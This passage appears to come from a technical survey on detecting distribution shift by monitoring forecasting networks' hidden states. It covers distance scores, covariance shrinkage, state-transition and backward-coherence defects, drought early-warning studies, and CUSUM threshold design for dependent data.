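where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe all normal states together. Give the day and night states a second axis, along which both clusters have mean 0 and variance 1. Moving a state from the centre of its cluster by 4 along this axis adds 16 to both terms, so the difference stays the same. Moving it outwards by 4 along the original axis adds 16 to the first term and only 4 to the second.

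The subtraction cancels the noise along every axis unrelated to the clusters, which may be most of the axes in a large network, but it also cancels any shift along those axes. On image models, Janiak and colleagues found that relative distance did better than plain distance in most settings, especially for pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned on the normal data.

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about how the reference states are distributed. The monitor stores these states and scores a new one by its distance to the closest, or to the $k$-th closest. Storing and searching them takes more memory and computation. The distance also gives every axis equal weight, so if the states vary widely along many axes, the normal gaps between them are large and can hide a small departure along an axis where they vary little.

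Covariance estimates also fail when there is too little data. A state with 1,024 components has a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. With fewer reference states than components, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more, the inverse exists but exaggerates the distances of new states. For example, if the covariance is estimated from 200 independent Gaussian states with 100 components each, the squared distances of those states average 99.5, close to the expected 100, but those of new states from the same distribution average 204. This happens because the estimated variance is too small along some axes, and inverting the matrix magnifies the error. A threshold based on the 200 fitted states would raise an alarm on almost every normal input. Consecutive states are also strongly correlated, so a reference period contains fewer independent states than steps.

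The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I,$$

where $D$ is the number of components. In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the narrow variance from 0.01 to 0.21 and cuts the score of $(0, 0.5)$ from 25 to 1.2. If the 0.01 was an estimation error, shrinkage has prevented a false alarm. If it was real, the monitor has lost its best evidence.

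Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tried different amounts of shrinkage on 77 measurements of how a transformer's output vector moves when some of its attention heads are switched off. Moving from full Mahalanobis weighting towards Euclidean distance improved AUROC by up to 0.08 in most settings, but slightly reduced it in a minority.

### What the state leaves out

Suppose a model predicts the flow through a filter from the pressure before it, $x_1$, and the pressure after it, $x_2$, and the model's hidden state depends only on the difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$. Pressures of 8 and 6 give $h = 2$. If both rise by 5, to 13 and 11, $h$ is still 2, so no score computed from $h$ can change, though a histogram of either sensor's readings would show the rise.

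The earlier bound on input-only scores is tighter here because $\delta$ is now the total variation distance between the distributions of states, which can be zero even when the distributions of inputs barely overlap. If the flow depends only on the pressure difference, the rise in pressure is harmless and the monitor should not raise an alarm. But if high pressure also opens a relief valve, the forecasts go wrong and the monitor misses it.

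*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that FeatureNorm, a score based on an image classifier's features, detected ink marks with an AUROC of 0.82 when they resembled the region of the image that the classifier relies on, but 0.56 when they did not. A likely reason is that marks unlike that region hardly affect the features. The pattern did not hold for colour charts in the picture, which the same score detected with an AUROC of about 0.60 whether or not they resembled that region.

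Forecasting models with instance normalisation remove each window's level, so a change of level affects their hidden states if it happens within a window but not if it happens between windows. Suppose the readings vary around their level with a standard deviation of 1, and the level rises by 1 halfway through the window. The window's mean is then 0.5 above the old level and its variance is 1.25. After normalisation, the first half averages −0.45 and the second half 0.45, so the step is still present in the model's input.

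As the window advances, the step moves towards the window's start and disappears when the last old reading drops out. With a window of 512 hourly readings, the monitor has about three weeks to detect change C. A simple monitor can remedy this by tracking each window's mean and standard deviation alongside the states, which adds little computation because the forecaster already calculates both.

### What pretrained forecasters keep

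Choi and colleagues measured how well three pretrained models preserve changes that occur inside a window. The models were Chronos-2; MOMENT, which was trained to fill in masked stretches of series; and TOTEM, which translates a series into codes from a learned list. They generated windows of 128 readings from a first-order autoregression with $\varphi = 0.6$ and a standard deviation of 0.075. Some windows were stationary. In others, the mean or the noise level changed halfway through, or the readings followed a linear trend. At full strength, the mean moved by 0.2 to 0.6, or roughly three to eight standard deviations. They then weakened the changes in steps, down to 8% of full strength.

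A linear classifier predicted the type of each window from the model's state. Comparison classifiers used simple statistics of the raw window, such as its mean, spread and quantiles, with or without measures of dynamics, such as the correlation between neighbouring readings. The table gives the macro-F1, which is the average across the four window types of a score combining precision and recall. Random guessing scores about 0.25.

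| Classifier's input | Full strength | 25% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 states | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| MOMENT states | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| TOTEM states | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Simple statistics | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Simple statistics with dynamics | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Performance fell gradually as the changes weakened. TOTEM's classifier began missing mean shifts early, increasingly labelling those windows stationary. With Chronos-2 and MOMENT, even weak changes in noise remained recognisable.

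The simple statistics are a hard baseline to beat. With dynamics included, they beat all three models on strong changes and did about as well as MOMENT on weaker ones. Chronos-2 had a clear advantage at 25% strength, and also at 12% with longer windows. At 12% strength with 512 readings, it reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the statistics.

The states also contain a good estimate of $\varphi$. When Choi and colleagues varied $\varphi$ from 0.3 to 1.1, a linear regression on Chronos-2's states predicted it with an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for MOMENT and for the statistics with dynamics, and 0.12 for TOTEM. A monitor on Chronos-2's states can therefore use information about changes A and B that the running example's one-number state lacks.

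At $\varphi = 1$, the series has a unit root: it becomes a random walk and no longer returns to its mean. Classical statistics treats this as a sharp boundary between stationary and non-stationary processes. The models' states changed smoothly with $\varphi$ and showed no jump at 1. This is unsurprising because 128 readings are rarely enough to tell 0.99 from 1. A builder who wants an alarm for the loss of stability would need a dedicated test.

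All these classifiers learned from labelled examples of each change, which a deployed monitor lacks. Without them, detection can be much worse. Suppose the state has 100 independent components with variance 1, and a shift moves one of them by three standard deviations. A classifier trained on labelled shifts can find that component and reach an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance, like residual energy, adds up the noise from every component, so its AUROC is about 0.67. With 1,000 components it would be about 0.56.

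### Detectors built on learned states

Han and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, built a nearest-neighbour monitor called TimeRep on MOMENT without retraining it. MOMENT divides a window of 512 observations into 64 patches, and TimeRep takes the vector for one patch from the 16th of 24 layers. The score is the Euclidean distance from this vector to the closest stored vector from normal data. To limit storage, TimeRep keeps only a subset of the normal vectors. It starts with a random one and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen, so that the subset covers the whole range of normal states. Limiting the subset to 1,000 vectors reduced accuracy only slightly.

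The test used the 250 series in the UCR Anomaly Archive and counted a success when the highest score in a series fell within 100 steps of the labelled anomaly. TimeRep succeeded on 77.6% of the series, compared with 66.8% for the best rival. MOMENT, fine-tuned and scored in the usual way by its output errors, succeeded on only 33%, so the network's hidden states were much better evidence of anomalies than its output errors.

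The 77.6% accuracy is too optimistic for a monitor that has to run live, because that version reads the patch in the middle of the window, so each score arrives about 256 steps late. Reading the last patch instead gives 72.8%. Both versions also add unfamiliar states to the store as they arrive, which would soon make a lasting regime change look normal. With a fixed store, reading the last patch gives 70.8%. Han and Lee chose the layer by comparing accuracy on the same archive. Their accuracy measure uses no threshold, so it doesn't count false alarms.

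They also tried Mahalanobis distance, but 20 of the 250 series had too little training data to invert the covariance matrix. They recommend Euclidean distance as the default.

*THEMIS* (Yadav, Sarveswaran and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden states of Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2. It compares the states in a batch of test data with each other, rather than with stored normal data, and flags those that fit the batch's dominant patterns poorly. Its F1 score on telemetry from the Curiosity rover was 78.8%, just above the best rival's 78.5%, but it scored below the best rival on data from the SMAP satellite (73.2% against 75.4%) and from a water treatment plant (71.6% against 74.6%). The design is poorly suited to detecting lasting changes, because a new regime that fills most of a batch would itself become the dominant pattern.

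A builder who can train the network can make its states easier to monitor. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) scale every state to length 1, which places it on a sphere, and train the network to cluster each class around its own direction. One encoder takes the series as input and another takes its frequency spectrum. Lunardi and colleagues treated each of 158 datasets in turn as normal and the others as shifted.

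When the shifted data came from the same kind of source as the normal data, their method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on multichannel series, compared with 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier. The gain on single-channel series was smaller, from 0.92 to 0.94, and an existing method did nearly as well.

The choice of score made an even larger difference. On the multichannel series, using a network also trained on outlier data, the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. On the same network, nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.97 and Mahalanobis distance 0.96, or 0.98 after rescaling the states to length 1 before estimating the covariance. These tests involved telling whole datasets apart, which is probably easier than separating two regimes of one machine. The training also requires class labels, which most forecasting data lack.

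In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) score the uncertainty of a hidden state instead of its position. Each encoder has a probability distribution over its weights, so they draw several sets of weights, encode the same window with each, and average the standard deviations of the state's components across the draws. They then divide this average by its value on the encoder's own training data. A ratio above 1 means the encoder is more uncertain than on that data.

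Across eight datasets, the ratio mostly rose with statistical distance from the training data but levelled off under large shifts. It can therefore still serve as an alarm, but it is a poor measure of severity. Toure and colleagues used it mainly to choose encoders for new data. On seven new datasets, they compared the three encoders with the lowest ratios against the three whose training data were statistically closest. Using the encoders with the lowest ratios raised the share of outcomes inside the 90% forecast intervals from 82% to 89% and reduced the mean squared error by 2%.

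The ratio was less useful for fine distinctions. Among the eight encoders with the lowest ratios, four chosen at random gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the four with the lowest ratios. An encoder is therefore not necessarily most useful on inputs that are familiar by this measure.

### The objection that distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole approach is misconceived because a distance between features measures whether the model's representation of an input is unusual, while the builder wants to know whether the input itself is unfamiliar. A model trained only on normal data has no reason to represent what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from normal ones.

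Their simplest example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. This task doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the hidden states for pictures of dogs fall among those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both normal and shifted images, to measure how much information the features had lost. They call its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. This claim is slightly too strong because a non-linear method might do better, but the oracle still gives a generous estimate of what a monitor could achieve without labelled shifts. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was over 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

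Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions, as in the example with 100 components. Keeping only the principal components that best revealed a particular set of shifted images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that helped with one set made others harder to detect, and without examples of the shift, the builder can't know which ones to keep.

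Li and colleagues extend the objection to Bayesian methods. With unlimited normal data, uncertainty about the weights vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. This is a good argument against using the raw uncertainty, but it doesn't clearly apply to a ratio like that of Toure and colleagues. For a linear layer fitted to $n$ states, the output variance due to uncertain weights is proportional to

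$$\frac{h^\top M^{-1} h}{n},$$

where $M$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over the training data. This shrinks everywhere as $n$ grows. Its average over the training data is $D/n$, so the ratio is $h^\top M^{-1} h / D$, which does not depend on $n$. The ratio is then a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from the origin and divided by $D$. It avoids the collapse but is still open to the objection about missing and irrelevant features.

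Janiak and colleagues accept that these scores often fail but think the failures are more manageable. They found that the same distance can work well on one pretrained image model and badly on another, and that the geometry of the normal features predicts much of the difference. They adjust this geometry by replacing each feature vector $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, choosing $\beta$ using normal data only. This usually worked better than leaving the vectors unchanged ($\beta = 0$) or scaling them to length 1 ($\beta = 1$). Scaling to length 1 also hides any shift that changes only a vector's length.

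In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight measurements of a classifier's features and output weights to predict which detection scores would suit it. They trained the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best score on the predicted shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80%. The method needs no shifted data for the new model, but someone still has to pick from the shortlist. It also can't restore information that the features lack.

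Some apparent failures of a monitor are errors in the test. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a class of documents that was used as the shifted data but was also in the normal data used to fit the monitor. Removing the class from the normal data and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 0.911. The same mistake is easy to make with time series, where the reference period may already include part of the new regime.

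The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the test was corrected. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier given labelled shifts had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. When the shifted data resembled the normal data, monitors fitted to normal data alone usually scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower, and 0.29 lower in the worst case.

Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers, mostly of images, and it is unclear how far it applies to forecasters. A classifier with three classes can discard most of its input, whereas a forecaster has to predict the values themselves. The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that pretrained forecasters keep a lot of information about changes inside a window. But the objection holds for the running example's forecaster, whose state contains nothing about $\varphi$.

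A builder can check for this before deployment by simulating important shifts on held-out data and training a linear classifier to detect them from the hidden states. If the classifier fails, the states probably lack the information, and the monitor should read another layer or the raw inputs. If the classifier succeeds but the distance misses the shifts, the builder can add a score along the classifier's direction, like the projected score for residuals, and keep the general distance for other shifts.

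## Monitoring how hidden states move

A distance score evaluates each hidden state separately, so it ignores the order in which states occur. Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of heating, pressing and cooling, and the model's state moves between three matching clusters. If the machine starts to run the cycle backwards, every state still falls in one of the three clusters, and the share of time spent in each cluster stays the same. Only the transitions between clusters are new, so a monitor has to score how the state moves to detect the change.

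### Step size

The simplest movement score is the length of each step, $\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert$. In the running example, where $h_t = \varphi_0 x_t$, change A multiplies the average squared step by five and change B divides it by five, although neither alters the distribution of the states. Step length therefore detects both changes, while a distance computed on this state misses them. Change C shifts only one step, by 2.2 standard deviations, so step length can detect it only at that step, whereas the distance reflects the shift for as long as it lasts.

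Step size can't detect the reversed cycle, because the distance between heating and pressing is the same in both directions. It also rises with any large but normal change in the input, such as the morning increase in electricity demand.

Movement scores add less when each state summarises a long window, because the state's position can then depend on the order of the readings in that window. For example, the states of Chronos-2 contain a good estimate of $\varphi$, so a change in dynamics also changes their position.

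### Transitions between clusters

To detect a new order, the builder can sort the reference states into clusters and count how often each cluster follows each other one. If cluster $j$ followed cluster $i$ on $N_{ij}$ occasions, the estimated transition probability is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}},$$

and the score of a new transition is $-\log p_{ij}$. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the score finite for transitions that never occurred in the reference period.

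The running example needs only two clusters, one for positive states and one for negative states. Neighbouring readings have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\varphi)/\pi$, which is 14% for $\varphi = 0.9$ and 33% for $\varphi = 0.5$. Change A raises the expected number of sign changes in 100 steps from 14 to 33, and change B lowers it from 33 to 14. Under change B, the average transition becomes more probable, so the score falls, as it did with density monitors. Comparing the transition frequencies in a window with their reference values detects both changes.

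A cruder score counts only transitions that are missing from the training data. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) computes the share of such transitions in a window, using sensor readings rather than hidden states. It notes that they may come from a fault or from a new use of the equipment. This score would detect the reversed cycle but would miss A and B, because all four transitions between positive and negative states occur in training.

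The number of clusters is a trade-off, because large clusters hide any movement inside them and small ones leave too little data for each transition. Fifty clusters give 2,500 possible transitions, and a year of hourly readings contains on average three or four examples of each.

Software testers were early users of this idea. *DeepCruiser* (2018) turns a recurrent network's hidden states into an abstract transition model, then separately measures how many of the model's states and transitions a set of test inputs covers. *Anomaly Detection in Video Data Based on Probabilistic Latent Space Models* (2020) clusters states by both position and rate of change, so each cluster also reflects a direction of movement. *LUNA* (2023) fits transition models to a language model's hidden states as it generates text and uses them to detect abnormal behaviour.

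Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) point out in *DeepCover* that an earlier method, which divided the state space into a fixed grid, ignores where the states actually lie. They instead clustered the states with k-means and trained a tree-based model to predict the network's errors from the clusters and transitions. The model's AUROC was above 0.80 on handwritten digits and spoken commands. This result provides little evidence about how well the method would detect regime changes, because it concerns errors on single inputs and the method needs labelled errors for training.

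*State-Transition-Aware Anomaly Detection Under Concept Drifts* (Li and Müller, 2023) presents a method called STAD. Here "state" means a regime together with the autoencoder trained on it, not a hidden state, and a "transition" is a switch between regimes. To detect a switch, STAD compares the positions of recent and older hidden vectors one component at a time, and it reports a change only if every component differs significantly. It would therefore miss a shift confined to one of 50 components. STAD also detected anomalies less well than an LSTM forecaster when the regime changed a little at every step, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.98 on the easier of two such series.

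### Recovering the previous state

Clusters discard detail, which a learned map can keep. The backward-coherence defect of Chang is the error that a second network $g$ makes when it tries to recover the previous state from the current one:

$$d_t = \lVert h_{t-1} - g(h_t)\rVert.$$

The monitor can compute $d_t$ as soon as the observation at time $t$ has updated the state. The map has the form

$$g(h) = h + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

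and $W_2$ and $b_2$ start at zero. At first, then, $g$ returns its input unchanged and the defect equals the step size. Training teaches $g$ which movements are usual, and the defect measures what remains.

Chang trains $g$ and the sequence model together, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert h_{t-1} - g(h_t)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The penalty therefore also changes the sequence model, pushing it towards states from which their predecessors are easy to recover. In simulations with independent inputs, $\lambda = 0.1$ reduced the total defect over a sequence by 43% and increased the prediction error by about 7%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduced the defect by only another 9% but increased the error by a further 47%.

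The running example shows what the defect adds to an ordinary residual. For $h_t = \varphi_0 x_t$, the best map is $g(h) = \varphi_0 h$, so the defect is $\varphi_0\,\lvert x_{t-1} - \varphi_0 x_t\rvert$. If the true coefficient becomes $\varphi_1$ while the readings keep a variance of 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[d_t^2] = \varphi_0^2\,(1 + \varphi_0^2 - 2\varphi_0\varphi_1).$$

The factor in brackets equals the variance of the forecast residual, so the defect also rises under change A and falls under change B. Under change C, the defect's one large error is 2.1 standard deviations, slightly less than the residual's 2.3.

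On this process, the defect detects nothing that the residual misses, because the process has the same statistics when run backwards. The direction of time could matter for a process that builds up slowly and collapses suddenly. In reinforcement learning, however, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports no measurable benefit from adding a backward model to a forward one.

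### What contraction implies after a regime change

Chang's theory assumes that the network's update is a contraction. For some $\rho < 1$, any two states $h$ and $h'$ that receive the same input $x$ must satisfy

$$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x)\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert h - h'\rVert.$$

In an Elman network with the usual squashing function, this holds if the matrix that multiplies the previous state never stretches a vector by more than a factor of $\rho$.

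Now imagine two copies of the network at the moment of a regime change. One has just left the old regime, and the other has always been in the new one. If both receive the same inputs from then on, the gap between their states shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ at every step. Chang uses this property to bound the state's average distance from $m$, the mean state of the new regime, $k$ steps after the change:

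$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{T+k} - m\rVert \le \rho^k(\Delta + \delta) + \sigma.$$

Here $T$ is the time of the change, $\Delta$ is the distance between the mean states of the two regimes, $\delta$ is the state's average distance from the old mean at time $T$, and $\sigma$ is the ordinary spread of states around $m$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the old regime's effect on the state halves about every three steps, and about 1% remains after 20 steps. With $\rho = 0.99$, halving can take 69 steps.

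Real networks can forget their starting state faster than the bound guarantees. Chang started two copies of a network from different states and gave them the same inputs. With $\rho = 0.9$, the gap between their states shrank by a factor of about 0.47 per step, because the squashing function flattens large values.

The transition signal is therefore short-lived, but the defect's normal level may also change for as long as the new regime lasts. The bound describes only how the state settles, not how well $g$ works afterwards. In the running example, the state has no memory of earlier states, so the effect of the old regime disappears at once. Even so, change A permanently raises the defect and change B permanently lowers it, while change C produces one spike and then almost nothing. Detecting spikes requires a threshold on single steps. Detecting a lasting change in level, which may be a rise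 or a fall, requires a score that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM.

Chang also tested how hidden states settle after a switch between activities, such as walking and sitting, in smartphone motion-sensor data. The average distance from the new activity's mean state fell from about 4.0 to 2.0 at the first step, then only to about 1.3 over the next 127 steps. The fitted decay factor was 0.998 per step, although the constraint on the network's weights guarantees that the trace of the old regime shrinks by a factor of 0.99 or less. Much of the remaining distance was therefore probably ordinary spread within the new activity, which doesn't decay, so the experiment is consistent with the bound but barely tests it.

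### Where trained networks break the assumptions

Contraction often fails in an LSTM. Its forget gates multiply each component of the stored memory by a number between 0 and 1, and a gate close to 1 keeps that component almost indefinitely. Chang notes that this is common in tasks that need long memory, such as language modelling or series with slow trends, and advises against using the framework for such tasks without modification.

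The theory also requires that each state contain all the information later states hold about the state before it, and that the errors of $g$ stay small. Training does not guarantee either condition, so the builder has to check both on data.

Chang's main theorem has a stronger conclusion, that the hidden state converges to a fixed limit, but it requires the drift $g(h_t) - h_t$ to have a finite total over infinite time. The running average of all past observations meets this requirement because each new observation moves it less than the last. But the hidden state of a network with fixed weights and constantly varying inputs normally keeps moving. In the running example with $\varphi_0 = 0.9$, the drift is $-0.1\,h_t$, which never dies away.

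A state that did converge would also make a poor monitor, because it would barely respond to new observations. After 1,000 steps, a new observation moves the running average by only a thousandth of the difference between the two. The defect can still be used as an empirical score, with a threshold set from normal data, but the convergence theorem does not justify that use.

The theory also provides a guaranteed enclosure, a region around the current state that must contain the limit. Its radius is the total length of all later steps. In simulations this radius was typically 17.5 times the true distance for autocorrelated inputs and 30.4 times for independent ones, because the state moves back and forth, making its path much longer than its net displacement. Summing the defects instead gave a much tighter region, but it enclosed the whole trajectory in only about 43% of runs. Chang raised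 this to 95% by enlarging the region by 15%. Both sums include future steps, so a live monitor can't compute either.

Evidence from economic data is only suggestive. Chang reports that the total defect rose at the start of every US recession in the sample, but gives no false-alarm rate. The penalised network's forecast error was about a quarter of an unpenalised network's but roughly a hundred times that of a classical vector autoregression.

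### Drought warnings from rainfall forecasters

Foo and Chang (2026) report the most detailed test of the defect as an alarm in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained small recurrent networks, with and without the penalty, to predict the next day's rainfall at individual weather stations in Texas, Germany, Turkey and Taiwan.

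The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Foo and Chang report a difference in mean squared error of at most 0.5%, though their results show gaps of up to 1.7% against a gated recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Even a 1.7% gap is small compared with the variation between stations.

The penalty also shortened the hidden state's path, the sum of all its step lengths, by 43–55%. This is partly expected, because the penalty begins as a penalty on squared step size. A network could also shorten the path by shrinking all its states and enlarging its output weights to compensate. Shrinking was not the main cause in one of Chang's earlier simulations, where the variance of the final state fell by only 6%. However, a shorter path does not show that the defect is a better alarm.

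Foo and Chang removed the seasonal cycle from the defect, standardised it using earlier drought-free years and applied a CUSUM calibrated to one false alarm a year. They did the same with a 90-day rainfall total, a proxy for the standard three-month drought index. A positive lead means the defect triggered its alarm first.

| Network and drought | Stations | Path length | Median lead (days) | Mean lead (days) | Runs in which the defect led |
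|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2010–2015 | 39 | −49% | +140 | +136 | 92% |
| Germany, 2018–2019 | 49 | −47% | +50 | +64 | 74% |
| Turkey, 2013–2014 | 24 | −55% | +13 | −92 | 54% |
| Taiwan, 2020–2021 | 22 | −43% | −17 | −49 | 48% |

(The path-length figure for Taiwan comes from a slightly different set of 21 stations.)

The defect had a large and consistent lead across stations in Texas but no overall advantage in Taiwan. There, it led by 72 to 127 days at five stations in the central mountains but lagged by 200 days or more at several on the eastern and southeastern coast.

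Each region supplied only one drought. The 39 stations, with ten training runs each, all recorded the same event, so they can't show that the defect would lead in the next Texan drought. Real droughts also have no known starting date, so a false alarm shortly before a drought counts as a lead. At one false alarm a year, about a third of 140-day periods would contain one. False alarms at that rate can't explain a lead in 92% of runs, but they make the small Turkish lead hard to interpret.

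Foo and Chang suggest that the defect gives earlier warning when a drought alters several weather variables before the rainfall total has fallen far. But the networks in these tests received only rainfall data. A simpler explanation is that the network uses a 30-day window of rainfall, while the index sums 90 days. Consistent with this, the defect signalled the start of Taiwan's early-summer rains a median of two days later than a 15-day rainfall total did over six seasons. A CUSUM on the number of dry days in the past month would be a useful comparison. Foo and Chang also did not compare the defect with an unpenalised network's residual, so it is unknown whether the penalty improves drought warnings.

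Results were clearer for simulated droughts with known starting dates, where temperature, soil moisture and wind were added as inputs. The defect detected 92% of these droughts after an average of 65 days, compared with 83% after 119 days for the index. However, the defect had a false-alarm ratio of 0.20, against 0.11 for the index, even though both thresholds had the same target rate. For simulated heavy rain, a CUSUM on rainfall detected 95% of events within about three days, and the defect only 14%.

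These alarms also depended on choosing the direction of the change beforehand. In a drought, consecutive dry days make the state easier to reconstruct, so the defect falls, much as it does after change B. The defect rises when heavy rain begins. Foo and Chang therefore had the CUSUM accumulate decreases for drought and increases for heavy rain. If it were set to the wrong direction, the shift in the defect would keep the sum near zero.

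It was not obvious in advance whether to monitor for rises or falls in the defect. Five weeks earlier, *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought-Flood Early Warning* (Foo and Chang, 2026) had reported that drought raises the defect. Its detector counted only increases, and it reported a 10-day lead over the index in the same Taiwanese drought and flood warnings several hours ahead of the official alert. The later paper reports that drought lowers the defect and claims no lead for floods. The two studies used different inputs and detectors, which may account for part of the disagreement. But some forecast errors that the earlier paper presents as results on observational data reappear in the later one as results on simulated data, so the earlier results deserve little weight.

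A builder who can't predict the direction of a change can run one CUSUM for increases and another for decreases. Each then needs a higher threshold to keep the same overall false-alarm rate, which delays detection somewhat.

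## Turning scores into alarms on dependent data

If 1% of normal scores exceed the alarm limit, an hourly stream produces a false alarm about every four days. With fifty sensors, each with its own limit and independent errors, at least one would raise a false alarm in about two hours out of five.

To get one false alarm a year from a single sensor, the builder needs a limit that about one in 8,760 normal scores exceeds. A year of reference data contains only about one such score, so the limit is hard to estimate from the data. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations. With that limit, the lasting offset after change C, which raises the residuals by 0.23 standard deviations, would take about five months on average to trigger an alarm.

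### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM detects such offsets sooner by accumulating evidence. Let $z_t$ be the score at time $t$, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data. The monitor starts at $S_0 = 0$, updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains what is wrong with a plain sum: its variance grows at every step, so it wanders ever further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting $k$ pulls the sum down during normal operation. The reset at zero stops a long quiet period from building up a debt that a later change would first have to pay off.

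The best $k$ is half the shift that the builder wants to detect. If the mean of normally distributed scores rises from 0 to $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio of one score is

$$\ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

A CUSUM with $k = \delta/2$ therefore sums log-likelihood ratios, apart from the constant factor $\delta$. If the scores are independent and the shift is exactly $\delta$, no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter average delay.

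The time until a false alarm varies widely around the average run length. If the average is 940 steps, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 is still roughly 10%.

### How long change C takes to detect

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund that covers both false alarms and delays. The average time to an alarm is

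$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean of the scores minus $k$. On normal data, $\Delta = -k$.

With the common choice of $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $\Delta = -0.5$ and $b = 6.166$ on normal data, which gives a false alarm about every 940 steps. After change C, $\Delta = 0.23 - 0.5 = -0.27$. The sum still drifts downwards, but more slowly, and reaches the threshold after about 160 steps.

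If $k$ is set to half the offset, 0.115, $h$ must rise to 13.5 to keep the same false-alarm interval. The sum then drifts upwards after change C, and the delay falls to about 90 steps. Neither delay accounts for the jump in the first residual, which would shorten each by only a few steps. The table also includes larger lasting shifts and a limit on single scores with the same false-alarm interval.

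| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Single score, limit 3.07 | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | CUSUM, $k=0.115$, $h=13.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 0.23 | 440 | 160 | 90 |
| 1 | 52 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

No column is best in every row, so choosing a monitor means favoring some size of change, whether deliberately or not. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run a single-score limit and a CUSUM together. This also helps with change C, because the single-score limit has about a 22% chance of catching the first jump immediately.

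With $k = 0.115$, raising $h$ from 13.5 to 22.9 makes false alarms ten times rarer but less than doubles the delay after change C, from 90 to about 170 steps.

### When scores depend on each other

All these figures assume independent scores. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 steps on average. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, false alarms come every 38 steps, because deviations in the same direction tend to follow each other and the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be if the scores were independent. With a correlation of −0.5, false alarms come every 743 steps, but real changes take longer to detect.

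The residuals of a good forecaster are nearly independent, but many other scores are not. For example, if each score is computed on a sliding window of 512 readings, consecutive scores share 511 of them.

One remedy is to set the threshold by simulation on streams that keep the dependence. A block bootstrap makes these streams by cutting held-out normal scores into blocks of consecutive steps, drawing blocks at random and joining them into long sequences. The builder then runs the CUSUM on each stream and records when it raises a false alarm. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes a search that repeatedly raises the threshold if the average run length is too short and lowers it if it is too long. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) instead limits the share of resampled streams with any false alarm, and rejects the configuration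 if no threshold meets the limit.

Blocks of one step destroy the dependence between scores, while very long blocks leave few distinct streams to draw. The default block length in *gridcp* (2026), a change-detection package, is the cube root of the number of observations. For a year of hourly scores that is 20 steps, less than one daily cycle, so a demand forecaster needs longer blocks.

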